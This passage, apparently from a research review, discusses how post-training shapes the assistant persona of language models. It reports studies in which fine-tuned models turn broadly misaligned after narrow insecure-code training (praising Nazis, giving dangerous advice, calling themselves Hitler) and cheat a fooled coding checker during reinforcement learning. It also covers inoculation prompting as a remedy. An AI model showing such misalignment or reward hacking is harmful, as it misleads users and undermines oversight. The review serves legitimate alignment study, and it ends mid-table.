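Šekrst gave each OLMo checkpoint the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. From the first billion tokens of pretraining to the four trillionth, the probability of "feelings" never rose much above 2%, and "access" ended at 96%. Supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens then raised "feelings" to 25%.

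Phrase counts explain the failure. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, compared with 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning data. The base model was completing the sentence the way people usually do, since "I don't have access" is about 34 times as common in Dolma as "I don't have feelings".

However, the base model had already learned to write as a chatbot during pretraining, and fine-tuning made that character the default. In 74% of the cases where the base model wrote in the first person as an AI, the prompt had begun a story about one.

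Šekrst then ran the tuned model with and without its template, on questions about consciousness, feelings, pain and similar matters.

| Share of continuations | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak as an AI in the first person | 1.8% | 5.2% | 33.8% |
| Deny, when asked directly | 41.2% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| Affirm, when asked directly | 30.0% | 32.4% | 8.0% |
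| Deny, after a prompt saying the model has no inner life | 53.6% | 48.8% | 92.0% |

In this experiment the template accounts for nearly all of the effect, whereas in Maczan's much of the effect remained without it. The difference may come from the prompts. One of Maczan's prompts is a question about what is happening computationally as the model generates its response, which already implies that the speaker is a machine. "Are you conscious?" could be addressed to a human, such as a coma patient. The same reasoning applies to the "feelings" test, which Šekrst ran in plain text at every stage. Its opening words are so much more common in post-training data than elsewhere that they can mark the text as an assistant's reply without any special tokens.

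Even inside the chat template, the tuned model did not always write as the same speaker. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when instructed to ignore its guidelines. Asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times out of 25, with details such as walks by the river and birdsong.

All these models are small (410 million to 1.4 billion parameters), and Dolma is only a stand-in for OLMo 2's corpus. The failed prediction may also not hold for newer corpora. For example, Olmo 3's base model calls itself GPT in about a quarter of its replies in a plain-text dialogue.

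### Entropy on a model's own writing

A document marker should work the same way no matter who wrote the text that follows it. The actor account also predicts that a tuned model will treat its own words differently from other people's. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested this by measuring the entropy of models' next-token predictions.

Tuned Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without a template. An entropy of H nats is equivalent to a choice among e^H equally likely tokens, so these medians correspond to about 1.02 and 5.7 tokens. But the two sets of text differ in format, author and subject, so this comparison alone can't show which of these accounts for the difference in entropy.

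G. and Lindsey therefore collected answers to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, from Llama and four other tuned models. They placed each answer in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or in plain text, and measured Llama's entropy on the text. Entropy was lowest on Llama's own answers in all three formats, by the widest margin in the assistant's turn. The format itself also affected entropy.

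To test whether Llama's answers are simply easy to predict, G. and Lindsey had five models read one another's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers.

The base version of Llama showed no such difference on these texts, and the format affected it only modestly. This condition, which Maczan's design lacked, shows that the special tokens have little effect before post-training. It is weaker evidence on whether a base model recognises its own writing, because the tuned version wrote the "own" answers. An experiment with OLMo-3 32B tests this more directly, because each checkpoint read text that it had generated itself.

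| Checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No lower entropy than on other models' text | No lower entropy |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After preference training (DPO) | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, with the largest further gain |

Supervised fine-tuning thus produced the effect only where the template marked an assistant's turn, and preference training extended it to text without that mark. Neither stage trains a model on its own current outputs, so G. and Lindsey were surprised that these stages were enough to produce the effect. However, each checkpoint reads different text, so if preference training also made OLMo's answers more predictable for any reader, that would account for part of the change.

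The effect grows with model size, from essentially zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion, though only two or three models were tested at each size. But Šekrst's 1-billion-parameter model still responded strongly to its template, so a template can influence what a model says even if the model doesn't recognize its own text.

### Surprise and planning

G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to surprise, which for a token with probability p is −ln p. When a model samples its own tokens, their average surprise equals the entropy H of its predictions. The researchers added single tokens of varying surprise S to a fixed text and measured how far the entropy of the next prediction changed:

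ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The sensitivity a was similar for the base model on web text, the tuned model on web text and the tuned model at the start of a chat reply. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat. To illustrate with invented values, suppose a is 0.2 and a token is 50% more surprising than expected. Entropy then rises by 10% on web text if β is 0 there, and falls by 20% in chat if β is −0.3.

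So even a base model becomes more confident after a run of unsurprising tokens, and its own low-temperature output has that effect on it. G. and Lindsey suggest, only as a possibility, that post-training amplifies this effect. If fine-tuning makes assistant text less surprising to the model, entropy would fall, which would make the next tokens less surprising, and so on. This would be recognition only in a weak sense, because the model would be responding to text it predicts well and wouldn't need any representation of who wrote it.

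Another of their experiments is harder to explain by familiar style. When asked to think of a food and explain its appeal, the tuned model picked the same few foods much more often than the base model did. The researchers then started the tuned model's reply with a few words about haggis, taken from its own answer to a request to describe haggis. The rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same words followed the request to describe haggis. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, and the base model showed the reverse. The tuned model had written the opening words used in both cases, but after the open request they didn't match the topic it would otherwise have written about.

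### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Asking models directly whether they wrote a text gives much less consistent results than these entropy measurements, which don't require a model to say anything about authorship. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on texts by all ten and concluded that they could not recognize their own writing. A model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time in such a test, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested between 13 and 21 models and found that accuracy depended heavily on the task and on whether the text appeared in the user's or the assistant's turn. Models also tended to claim the texts they judged better written as their own.

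*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent models can tell when someone else wrote part of their turn, though they sometimes rely on superficial traces of formatting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may compare the text with its earlier intentions. G. and Lindsey found support for this in Llama. Replacing the stored representation of the user's request changed the model's judgment of whether its reply had been started for it, and this effect didn't pass through the representations of surprise and entropy. Reporting authorship is therefore a separate ability from responding to it with a change in entropy, and failure at one isn't evidence that a model lacks the other.

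G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested whose writing a model recognises as its own. Tuned Llama 3.1 70B read one-sentence summaries of news articles and judged whether it had written them. It put the probability at 85–88% for its own summaries and close to zero for summaries by people, but it was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries as its own. When it had written the summaries in character, it put the probability at 89% for those written as a librarian and 5% for those written as a pirate. G. concludes that "this is really Assistant-recognition".

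The Assistant also served as a point of comparison when the model judged texts while playing another character. For the most distinctive characters, such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of whether the model claimed to have written a text was how much lower its entropy on that text was in character than as the Assistant. G. tried 22 other personas as the comparison, and the Assistant remained among the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. G. suggests that the model may be running a likelihood-ratio test, with "the Assistant wrote this" as the rival hypothesis. This is speculative, and the entropy rule predicts claims by new characters only moderately well (correlation 0.47).

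Low entropy can't be the only basis for these claims. Llama's entropy is very low on famous passages it has memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, but it still denies having written them.

### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps where the Assistant lies among the characters a model can play. The researchers had three tuned models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged the activations for each role. They defined the assistant axis as the average for the default Assistant minus the mean of the role averages. This axis nearly matches the direction along which the roles vary most, with consultants and analysts near the Assistant's end and bards and ghosts at the other.

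When Lu and colleagues pushed a tuned model away from the Assistant persona, it more readily took on other identities. When told to be an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally responded that Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it responded that it had been born in São Paulo.

The researchers also added the axis to the activations of two base models while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual calling. Much of the Assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from pretraining, with the association with being an AI coming later. Because the researchers took the axis from tuned models, the experiment doesn't show that a base model would single out this direction on its own.

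Inside the template, conversations about code or editing kept the models near the Assistant's end, but conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved them away. The user's latest message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. The special tokens were the same throughout, and a model that treated them as conclusive evidence about the speaker should not drift. The template must therefore be strong evidence that later text can outweigh. Lu and colleagues describe post-training as only loosely tethering a model to its persona.

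### Document marker or self-recognition

The view that the template acts as a document marker better explains what models say about themselves. It explains why disclaimers become more common inside the template, why other clues that the speaker is a machine can partly substitute for the template, and why a small model shows the effect without recognising its own text. But the recognition account better explains why a large model's entropy is lower on its own answers than on other models' answers to the same questions in plain text, where there is no marker to account for the difference.

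The persona selection model offers a good explanation of why a language model's entropy is lower on its own text: the language model recognises a character, which requires no notion of authorship. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the Assistant would choose the first 98% of the time, while other speakers would choose it 40% of the time. If the language model's own text has left it 99% sure that the Assistant is speaking, it gives the first word a probability of 97%, and the entropy is 0.12 nats. If another model's text has lowered that confidence to 50%, the probability is 69% and the entropy is 0.62 nats.

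The low entropy itself may also come from the kind of document. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that tuned models have two to five times fewer plausible next tokens than base models. When they started a base model's reply with a few words in an assistant's style, the range of plausible tokens narrowed similarly. They infer that tuning steers a model towards predictable continuations that the base model already had. However, their experiment does not reproduce the difference between a model's own text and another's.

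The reply has more difficulty explaining the pirate experiment. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to speak as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate answers. If the models were recognising a shared character, each should have had about the same entropy on every model's pirate answers. A supporter can say that Llama's pirate and Qwen's pirate are different characters, but this defines a character as whatever one particular model writes, so recognising it is hardly different from recognising one's own output. Such characters also can't have come ready-made from the pretraining corpus. The persona view can be consistent with this result if post-training builds a new and very specific speaker, but not if it only selects one already learned in pretraining.

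A sharper test would compare a tuned model's own answers with answers by other models to which it assigns the same probability, token by token. If its entropy were still lower on its own answers, familiarity with a character's style would be a poor explanation. If the difference disappeared, the model would have been responding to the Assistant's style, regardless of who wrote the answers.

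## Fine-tuning experiments: what narrow data implies about speaker and setting

If post-training examples are evidence about who the Assistant is, a few hundred examples on one small subject should change a model's behaviour on many others. Researchers test this by fine-tuning a model on narrow data and asking it about other subjects. Most start from a tuned model, so the fine-tuning changes an Assistant the model already has.

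### Old bird names

In an experiment published in December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a tuned model from OpenAI, to name species of birds. Each answer in the training data was one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. After this training, GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona, although the answers were only names, with no dates or old-fashioned prose. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and reuses the data.

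Bayes' rule accounts for this. If an obsolete name is five times as likely to come from a speaker of the 1830s as from a modern one, ten such names multiply the odds by nearly ten million. The weak response of some models is harder to explain. Betley's group found a much weaker effect in open models. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it on 600 examples built from the same names, at most 10% of the answers to general questions sounded nineteenth-century. These models may not know which period the names belong to, or they may have learned only to give old names when asked for birds, which fits the training data as well as a nineteenth-century speaker does. Another of Clarke's experiments, described below, favours the second explanation.

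### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment is a similar spread of harmful behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". Researchers usually measure the effect by asking eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and having another model judge the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviour that appeared nowhere in the training data, including praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice.

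Two control datasets help to identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests to give a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Betley's group suggested that the second was harmless because the assistant's replies can be explained without assuming malice. Comparing the second control with the original insecure-code dataset favours the persona selection model over the actor account. This comes close to the test that separates the two, since the replies are identical and only the reason for them differs.

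A simpler explanation is that training changes a model more when the model gives the text a low probability. Training raises a token's score with a push proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is therefore about ten times as strong for an insecure token at 1% as for one that the request has made 90% likely. The requests with a legitimate purpose may have prevented misalignment partly because they made the insecure code more likely, so training on it changed the model less.

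Experiments that start from a base model are rarer, but they are more informative because no earlier training has established an Assistant. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned base models on the code and compared two chat templates that labeled the speakers differently.

| Training data | Misaligned answers as "User_2" | Misaligned answers as "Assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 1.6% | 2.6% |
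| Insecure code | 5.6% | 58.2% |

The insecure code multiplied the rate by about 22 for the "Assistant" and by 3.5 for "User_2". A general shift towards harmful text should have raised both rates by similar factors, so what the models had learned about assistants in pretraining seems to matter. An assistant that puts security holes in a user's program is betraying someone, whereas an anonymous user who does the same may just be a poor programmer. The label "Assistant" may also suggest one speaker who is the same in every conversation, while "User_2" could be a different person each time, so bad code from one is little evidence about the next. This second explanation doesn't require malice, but it too depends on an inference about the speaker.

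*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose pretraining data differed in its content about AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, including models that had behaved better beforehand. If fine-tuning works by leading models to infer a malicious assistant, as the persona account holds, pretraining on text about well-behaved AI might be expected to protect them. But thousands of fine-tuning examples can outweigh almost any prior, so the result is weaker evidence against that account than it seems. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did find that pretraining had an effect in an artificial setting. More exposure to the misaligned version of a task in pretraining made later misalignment spread further, but only when the task was hard to learn.

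### Explanations without a speaker

Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. Using the activations of tuned models that had not yet had any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt. They then trained the models on insecure code or bad advice and scored their answers for harmfulness. The farther a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. Before this training, the correlation was −0.07.

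That figure overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances before computing the correlation, and they reported the layer that gave the best result. If the remaining variation is random, averaging groups of 20 can turn a correlation of −0.25 into one of about −0.75.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data in another format while keeping its content. Bad medical advice, for example, became a programming function that returned the same advice. Training on the code versions instead of the advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In another test, they gave models they had not fine-tuned either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. Harmfulness had fallen with distance after training on insecure code, but it did not in either of these cases. They conclude that emergent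 misalignment differs from acquiring a general evil persona.

These results are easier to reconcile with a persona that depends on context, and they count against the idea that one evil character takes over everywhere. Each prompt is evidence about who is replying, so a character learned from insecure code should appear most in conversations that resemble requests for code, while an instruction to be evil applies to every prompt. Format can also change what a reader would infer. A wrong line in a function looks like a bug, but the same falsehood told to a patient looks reckless or cruel. However, Li's distance measure gives a numerical prediction before training begins, and the persona account has not produced one for these prompts.

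Evidence from prompts is mixed. If examples reveal a speaker, putting them in a prompt should have a similar effect to training on them. Betley and colleagues could not reproduce emergent misalignment this way, though Li and colleagues cite a later paper by Afonin and others that did.

The spread also follows a regular pattern across models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, and compared the rates of that behaviour on trained and untrained subjects. The rates approximately fit

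Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, a rate of 50% on the trained subject would go with 31% on the new one, and 90% with 61%. For a given pair of subjects, different models fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth well for flattery (median R² of 0.94) but less well for unsafe advice (0.67).

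Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slope depended on which layers they trained. In models trained on bad medical advice and tested on home repairs, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The examples were the same in both cases, so they implied the same things about their author. How far a behaviour spreads must therefore also depend on where in the network training can store it. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained, so a persona account would have to explain why flattery belongs to a speaker's whole character more than recklessness does.

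Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before the narrow training could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Activations from both the pretrained model and the tuned one could predict this, so part of the pattern predates post-training.

Some reported effects depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the harmful data could misalign the model again.

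*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided most of the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. There can't be a strict size threshold, however, because Mukherjee's much smaller models readily spread unsafe advice.

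Subliminal learning is the clearest case of a trait spreading without any inference about an author. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained on the lists acquires the trait. Clarke and colleagues note that this works only if the teacher and student start from the same parameters. If the numbers contained evidence about their author that any capable model could use, students with different starting parameters should acquire the trait too.

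Other side effects do transfer between models but are hard for people to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. Machine learning researchers who read 64 such datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model was right 86% of the time. The data therefore contained usable clues, but people could not reliably find them by asking who would write it. Ye and colleagues selected datasets with surprising side effects, so these effects are harder to predict than those of typical training data.

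### Inoculation prompting

The insecure code with innocent requests suggests a remedy. In inoculation prompting, which groups led by Tan and by Wichers proposed in 2025, developers add an instruction that asks for the harmful behaviour to the harmful training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. Like the innocent requests, the instruction both explains the bad replies and makes them less surprising, so the persona account and the simpler one both predict that it will help. Both also predict that an irrelevant instruction will do little, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found this.

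Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation alongside two other remedies: mixing harmful data with ordinary data, and training on ordinary data afterwards. All three reduced misalignment on the standard questions. But when the researchers made the questions resemble the prompt, template or setting that had accompanied the harmful examples, the misbehaviour often returned.

| Training | Model | Standard questions | Questions resembling the training context |
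|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.4% |
| Insecure code with innocent requests | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The second row is the most striking because the standard questions revealed almost no misbehaviour, even though nine-tenths of the training data was insecure code. The last row qualifies the original control result. In GPT-4.1, the innocent requests confined the misbehaviour to settings like the one in training rather than removing it. The corresponding rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%, and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero in both settings.

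Inoculated models behaved similarly. In one experiment, the training data combined many ordinary examples with 90 distinctively formatted answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format. With inoculation, the figure was 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the models from those seven runs called themselves Hitler nearly every time.

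Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt sometimes had the same effect, even when they gave the opposite instruction, though results varied greatly between training runs. This is hard to explain as an inference about the speaker, because a speaker who has been told not to do something should be less likely to do it. The model seems to have partly learned to associate the behaviour with the form of the prompt, regardless of its meaning.

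A further experiment supports the explanation based on surprise. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, with an inoculation prompt, on false answers to trivia questions. With the prompt restored, the model gave misaligned replies to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. In two other models, this misbehaviour increased as the probability the model had assigned to the training answers decreased.

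Further training can remove much of the misalignment that inoculated models still show when given the inoculation prompt. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained three such models to answer with the prompt as they did without it, and misalignment under the prompt fell to near zero.

### Why ordinary examples can strengthen a behaviour

In Dubiński's experiments, ordinary data limited the settings in which a model misbehaved. Clarke and colleagues found cases where a behaviour was almost absent unless ordinary data was added.

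In one experiment, every request that received an obsolete bird name contained a marker, the user name Michael. Ordinary examples, in which users with other names received bird names from the same book that are still in use, were then added. With only the 600 marked examples, Qwen3-8B gave nineteenth-century answers to 8.1% of general questions that contained the marker. With 20,000 ordinary examples added to the same 600, the rate rose to 71.9%. Gemma-3-4b-it reached 77.3%. The rates stayed low when the questions contained other names.

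The open models could therefore connect the names with their period, but the original data did little to make them apply that connection outside requests for birds.

Longer training doesn't explain the increase. When Clarke and colleagues gave Gemma the same total number of examples but only 100 marked ones, the rate was 7.7%. General instruction data had no effect when used instead of the modern bird names. The most effective additions were modern names for the same species that had obsolete names in the marked examples. These names differ from the marked answers in little except their period. The model judging the answers was lenient, so the exact percentages are less certain than the difference between them.

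To explain the effect, Clarke and colleagues use ridge regression, a statistical method that penalises large weights. Suppose a model's tendency to show the trait is the sum of a weight t for the task, here naming birds, and a weight m for the marker. There are n marked examples, which show the trait, and k ordinary ones, which don't. Training then minimises

n(t + m − 1)² + kt² + at² + cm².

The first term is small when the two weights add up to 1, so that marked examples produce the trait. The second is small when the task alone doesn't produce it. The last two terms are the penalties, and c is much larger than a because a name is only a small part of a prompt and would need a large weight to have the same effect as the task. Setting the derivatives to zero gives (k + a)t = cm = n(1 − t − m), and therefore

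m = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + k)).

A general question that contains the marker doesn't ask for a bird, so only m affects the answer. The table uses 5,000 marked examples and the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Ordinary examples | Weight on the task | Weight on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
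| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without ordinary examples, the easiest way for the model to fit its training data is to attribute the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't appear in conversation. Ordinary examples of the same task rule out that solution, and the model attributes the trait to the marker instead. If the ordinary examples only partly resemble the marked ones, Clarke and colleagues multiply k by a number between 0 and 1. For unrelated data the number is 0, so adding more has no effect.

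The regression describes what a trait becomes attached to, but it doesn't explain the trait itself. Nothing in the equation links an old name for a hawk to a nineteenth-century speaker, so a full explanation still needs the associations the model learned in pretraining. The regression also can't explain the original result, in which GPT-4.1 took on the persona in general conversation without a marker or contrasting examples. Nor does it explain why a very large number of marked examples can be enough without ordinary ones, as when Gemma trained on at least 50,000 number lists from a German-speaking teacher.

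The effect of contrast doesn't require a speaker. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a white patch in one corner. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. That error rate was 60.5% after the researchers added correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data.

Developers who use inoculation prompting would normally mix inoculated examples with ordinary ones, which can make a model more misaligned under the inoculation prompt. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of cheating on simple tasks, all with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The figure rose to 15.7% when 80% of the examples were replaced with ordinary answers under a normal prompt. Testing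 a model trained only on the cheating examples would have missed most of this effect.

### Distance from the default persona

Even without contrasting examples in the training data, some behaviours stay in the context where they were trained, while others spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas for particular contexts. Training in a context close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads. Training in a more distant context mostly changes a local persona, so the behaviour stays in that context.

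They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tasks, under 15 different system prompts. This gave 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured each prompt's distance from the default by running 10,000 web texts through the model with and without the prompt and comparing the average activations. Greater distance correlated with narrower generalisation, at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, averaged over the four behaviours. Distance therefore accounts for roughly half the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. They treat distance as a guide to which contexts will be narrower than others, but don't use it to forecast how far a behaviour will spread.

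Correlation alone can't show that distance matters, so they also changed the distance. They first trained Qwen to continue web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under its default prompt, then trained it to cheat under the mentor prompt. The first step reduced the narrowness of the cheating from 18.5 points to about zero. It reduced the narrowness of goblin mentions much less, from 61.9 to 51.3, although the distance from the default had almost vanished. Something besides distance must have kept the goblin mentions mostly limited to the mentor prompt.

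If changes to the default persona make a behaviour spread, keeping that persona fixed should confine it. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss under the training prompt + KL(p₀ ‖ q).

Here p₀ is the original model's distribution of replies under the default prompt, and q is the new model's. With this penalty, Qwen still mentioned goblins in 61% of its replies under the training prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%.

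Zhao and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning, on coding problems whose automatic checker a model could fool. Ordinary training raised accuracy under the training prompt from 38% to 45% but led the model to cheat in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, accuracy was 44%, and the model cheated in at most 0.2% of its answers under every prompt. In this experiment, the model hardly cheated even under its training prompt, so the penalty did more than confine cheating to that prompt. They suggest that the penalty made the model cheat too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce cheating.

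The hierarchy model fits inoculation prompting reasonably well. An instruction to be malicious should evoke a persona far from the default, so behaviour learned under it should stay confined to that persona. An irrelevant instruction leaves the model close to its default, so it should do little to stop the behaviour from spreading.

Clarke's results are harder to reconcile with the hierarchy model. A user's name should hardly change the persona, so the model predicts that behaviour learned with the name Michael in the prompt will spread to other users. Yet after training with contrasting examples, the nineteenth-century persona was largely confined to prompts that contained Michael. The results probably differ from Zhao's because Zhao's 120 models were each trained with only one system prompt, and so had no contrasting examples. Distance from the default may determine which prompts a behaviour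 spreads to when the training data doesn't, and contrasting examples can override that effect.

Zhao's penalty may work by supplying contrast. The researchers obtained almost the same confinement by mixing in replies the original model gave under its default prompt. Like Clarke's ordinary examples, those replies show the model behaving normally when the training prompt is absent.

The hierarchy model does not readily explain Dubiński's finding that prompts with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt can bring a behaviour back. Such prompts might still produce activations close to those of the inoculation prompt. Measuring the distance between the activations would test this directly.

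### Teaching a model what a label means

Inoculation prompts rely on meanings that the model already knows. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach a model a new meaning between pretraining and post-training. They added a new token to the vocabulary of the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, and then continued its pretraining on 600 million tokens. Half of this data came from synthetic documents describing AI systems that behave normally except in a special mode, named by the new token, in which they behave unsafely.

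Next, they trained the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations to teach it a chat template. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, under system prompts that placed it in the special mode, and tested it without the token.

| | Risky advice | Other kinds of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49% | 41% |
| With the documents about the special mode | 21% | 17% |

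The same system prompts did not reduce misalignment without the documents, so the label depended on the meaning the documents gave it. The model also kept harmless habits from the same training examples. For instance, when the risky advice was in German, the model still answered in German outside the special mode. The documents had linked the mode to unsafe behaviour, not to language. This is direct evidence that what a base model reads about a setting can affect which parts of later training it carries into other settings.

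Part of the effect depended little on what the documents said. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote comparison documents in which the special mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These documents also reduced misalignment, by an average of 9 points for risky advice and 13 points for other kinds. Describing any special mode may teach a model that behaviour can differ between settings.

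Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than this method did, and reduced other misalignment by about the same amount. Increasing the synthetic documents from 300 million tokens to 1.8 billion raised the rate of risky advice from 26% to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that after enough documents, the examples of bad behaviour outweigh the statements that limit it to the special mode. The method did not work in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and had mixed results in one with 550 billion.

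System prompts that described a similar mode in ordinary words, without the token, also raised the rate of risky advice, from 21% to between 38% and 51%. These prompts had produced no risky advice before the model was fine-tuned on it, so the model had linked its new behaviour to a wider range of settings than the documents described.

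## Elicitation experiments: what post-training draws out and what it adds

A few hundred examples can change how a model describes itself and treats its users, but that doesn't show the model has gained new abilities. The strong form of the elicitation view is that pretraining supplies nearly all the knowledge and skills, and post-training mostly selects a format and manner the model has already learned. The classic evidence for this dates from 2023 and 2024, when post-training was much lighter than it is today. Most later tests involve mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

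### A thousand examples, three examples, or replies alone

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this claim the superficial alignment hypothesis. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 pairs of requests and replies, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 test requests, raters judged its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%. A base model therefore needs little data to start replying like an assistant. The experiment is weaker evidence about skill, because raters chose the reply they preferred and didn't mark answers right or wrong.

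*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt called URIAL instead of training the model. URIAL has three examples and a short set of rules, about 1,000 tokens in total, and is much shorter than the fourteen conversations that Askell and colleagues used. OpenAI's models scored the replies from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for the tuned version.

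Lin and colleagues also examined the replies of tuned Llama 2 7B token by token. At 77.7% of positions, the base model's most probable token was the one the tuned model had chosen. Many of the tokens that differed most were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of a reply. Inference about document type would produce this pattern, because the base model was given the tuned model's reply up to each position, and an opening like "Thank you for asking!" already identifies the text as an assistant's reply.

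High agreement can still hide an important difference. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and the other 5% could be very hard to choose.

URIAL did less well when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10 (*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, 2024).

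| Model | Base version with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
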